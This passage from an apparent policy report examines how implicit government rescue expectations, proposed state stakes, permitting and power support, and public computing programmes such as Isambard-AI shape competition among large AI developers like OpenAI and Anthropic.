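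A guarantee can help a company even if the government never pays anything. Suppose a developer wants to borrow $10 billion for a year and has a 5% chance of failing and repaying nothing. If lenders can earn 4% safely elsewhere, they will charge about 9.5% to cover the risk. If they think the government would rescue the developer in three out of five failures, their chance of losing the money drops to 2% and they will charge about 6.1%. The developer saves about $335 million in interest. An equally risky rival that is too small for anyone to expect a rescue still pays 9.5%.

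Cheap credit also encourages the favoured company to build more than it can afford, because taxpayers would bear part of the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. The borrowing advantage can be temporary. The Government Accountability Office found in 2014 that America's largest banks had borrowed more cheaply than smaller ones during the financial crisis, but that the gap had since shrunk or reversed.

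Lenders might expect a rescue despite the denials, because OpenAI's failure would hurt the companies that borrowed to build its data centres. Warren calculated that OpenAI's commitments exceeded its expected revenue by up to $300 billion. Her estimate assumes that sales level off at $200 billion a year and omits the company's other costs, so the gap could be smaller or larger. Anthropic's suppliers face a similar risk because it has $895 billion of commitments. The expectation of a rescue might therefore give OpenAI little advantage over Anthropic but help both compete with a newcomer.

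### Government stakes, land and power

Altman later suggested that the government should own part of the industry. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had offered the government a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion, under a plan in which other leading American developers would give up equal shares (Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*). It was unclear whether Anthropic, Google or Meta would agree. The government had already acquired a 10% stake in Intel for $8.9 billion in 2025.

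Such a plan could let the public share the profits from AI, which was Altman's argument for it. It would also give the government a financial reason to protect the leaders. At valuations of $852 billion for OpenAI and $1.3 trillion for Anthropic, a 5% stake in each would be worth about $108 billion in total. A rule or a new competitor that reduced their value by a tenth would cost the government almost $11 billion.

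Government help with land and electricity already favours large projects. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for big data centres, open federal land to them and consider financial support. Projects could qualify if they cost at least $500 million or needed more than 100 megawatts of new power. Unlike SB 53's exemption, which benefits small companies, this threshold excludes them.

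Federal loans can benefit a large company indirectly too. In November 2025, two weeks after Friar's interview, the Energy Department lent $1 billion to the power company Constellation to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island. Microsoft had agreed to buy the plant's electricity for 20 years. Constellation must repay the loan, and the reactor will add power to a regional grid that needs it. But the government also took on part of the risk of supplying electricity to Microsoft, one of the industry's richest firms.

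### Public computing for entrants

Governments can also fund computing that smaller organisations share. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure, about $69 million a day in the first nine months of 2026, is a comparison for judging how much these programmes can do.

| Programme | Announced cost | Equivalent in Anthropic's computing spending |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource (United States), as a federal task force proposed it in 2023 | $2.6 billion over six years | 38 days |
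| Isambard-AI (Britain) | £225 million, or about $300 million | 4 days |
| AI gigafactories (European Union) | €20 billion, or about $23 billion, partly from private investors | 11 months |

The American programme began in 2024 as a much smaller pilot, with computing power equal to about 5,000 H100s. It mainly serves university researchers, and Nvidia and Microsoft donated part of the computing. California's SB 53 created a group to plan a public cluster called CalCompute, but did not provide the money to build it. The European Union focuses more on helping companies, and lets start-ups use its existing public supercomputers for AI.

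None of the machines now running could support a serious challenger to Anthropic. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips. On the same assumption of 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, training one model with 10^26 operations would occupy the whole machine for about 17 months while its other users waited. A model with 10^27 operations would take nearly 15 years.

Public computing is much more useful to a company that adapts an existing open-weight model. A job that would cost $50,000 at $2 a chip-hour would occupy all of Isambard-AI for less than five hours, or a tenth of it for two days. But such a company depends on other developers to publish good models, and most of those developers are the Chinese firms that American trade controls are meant to slow down.
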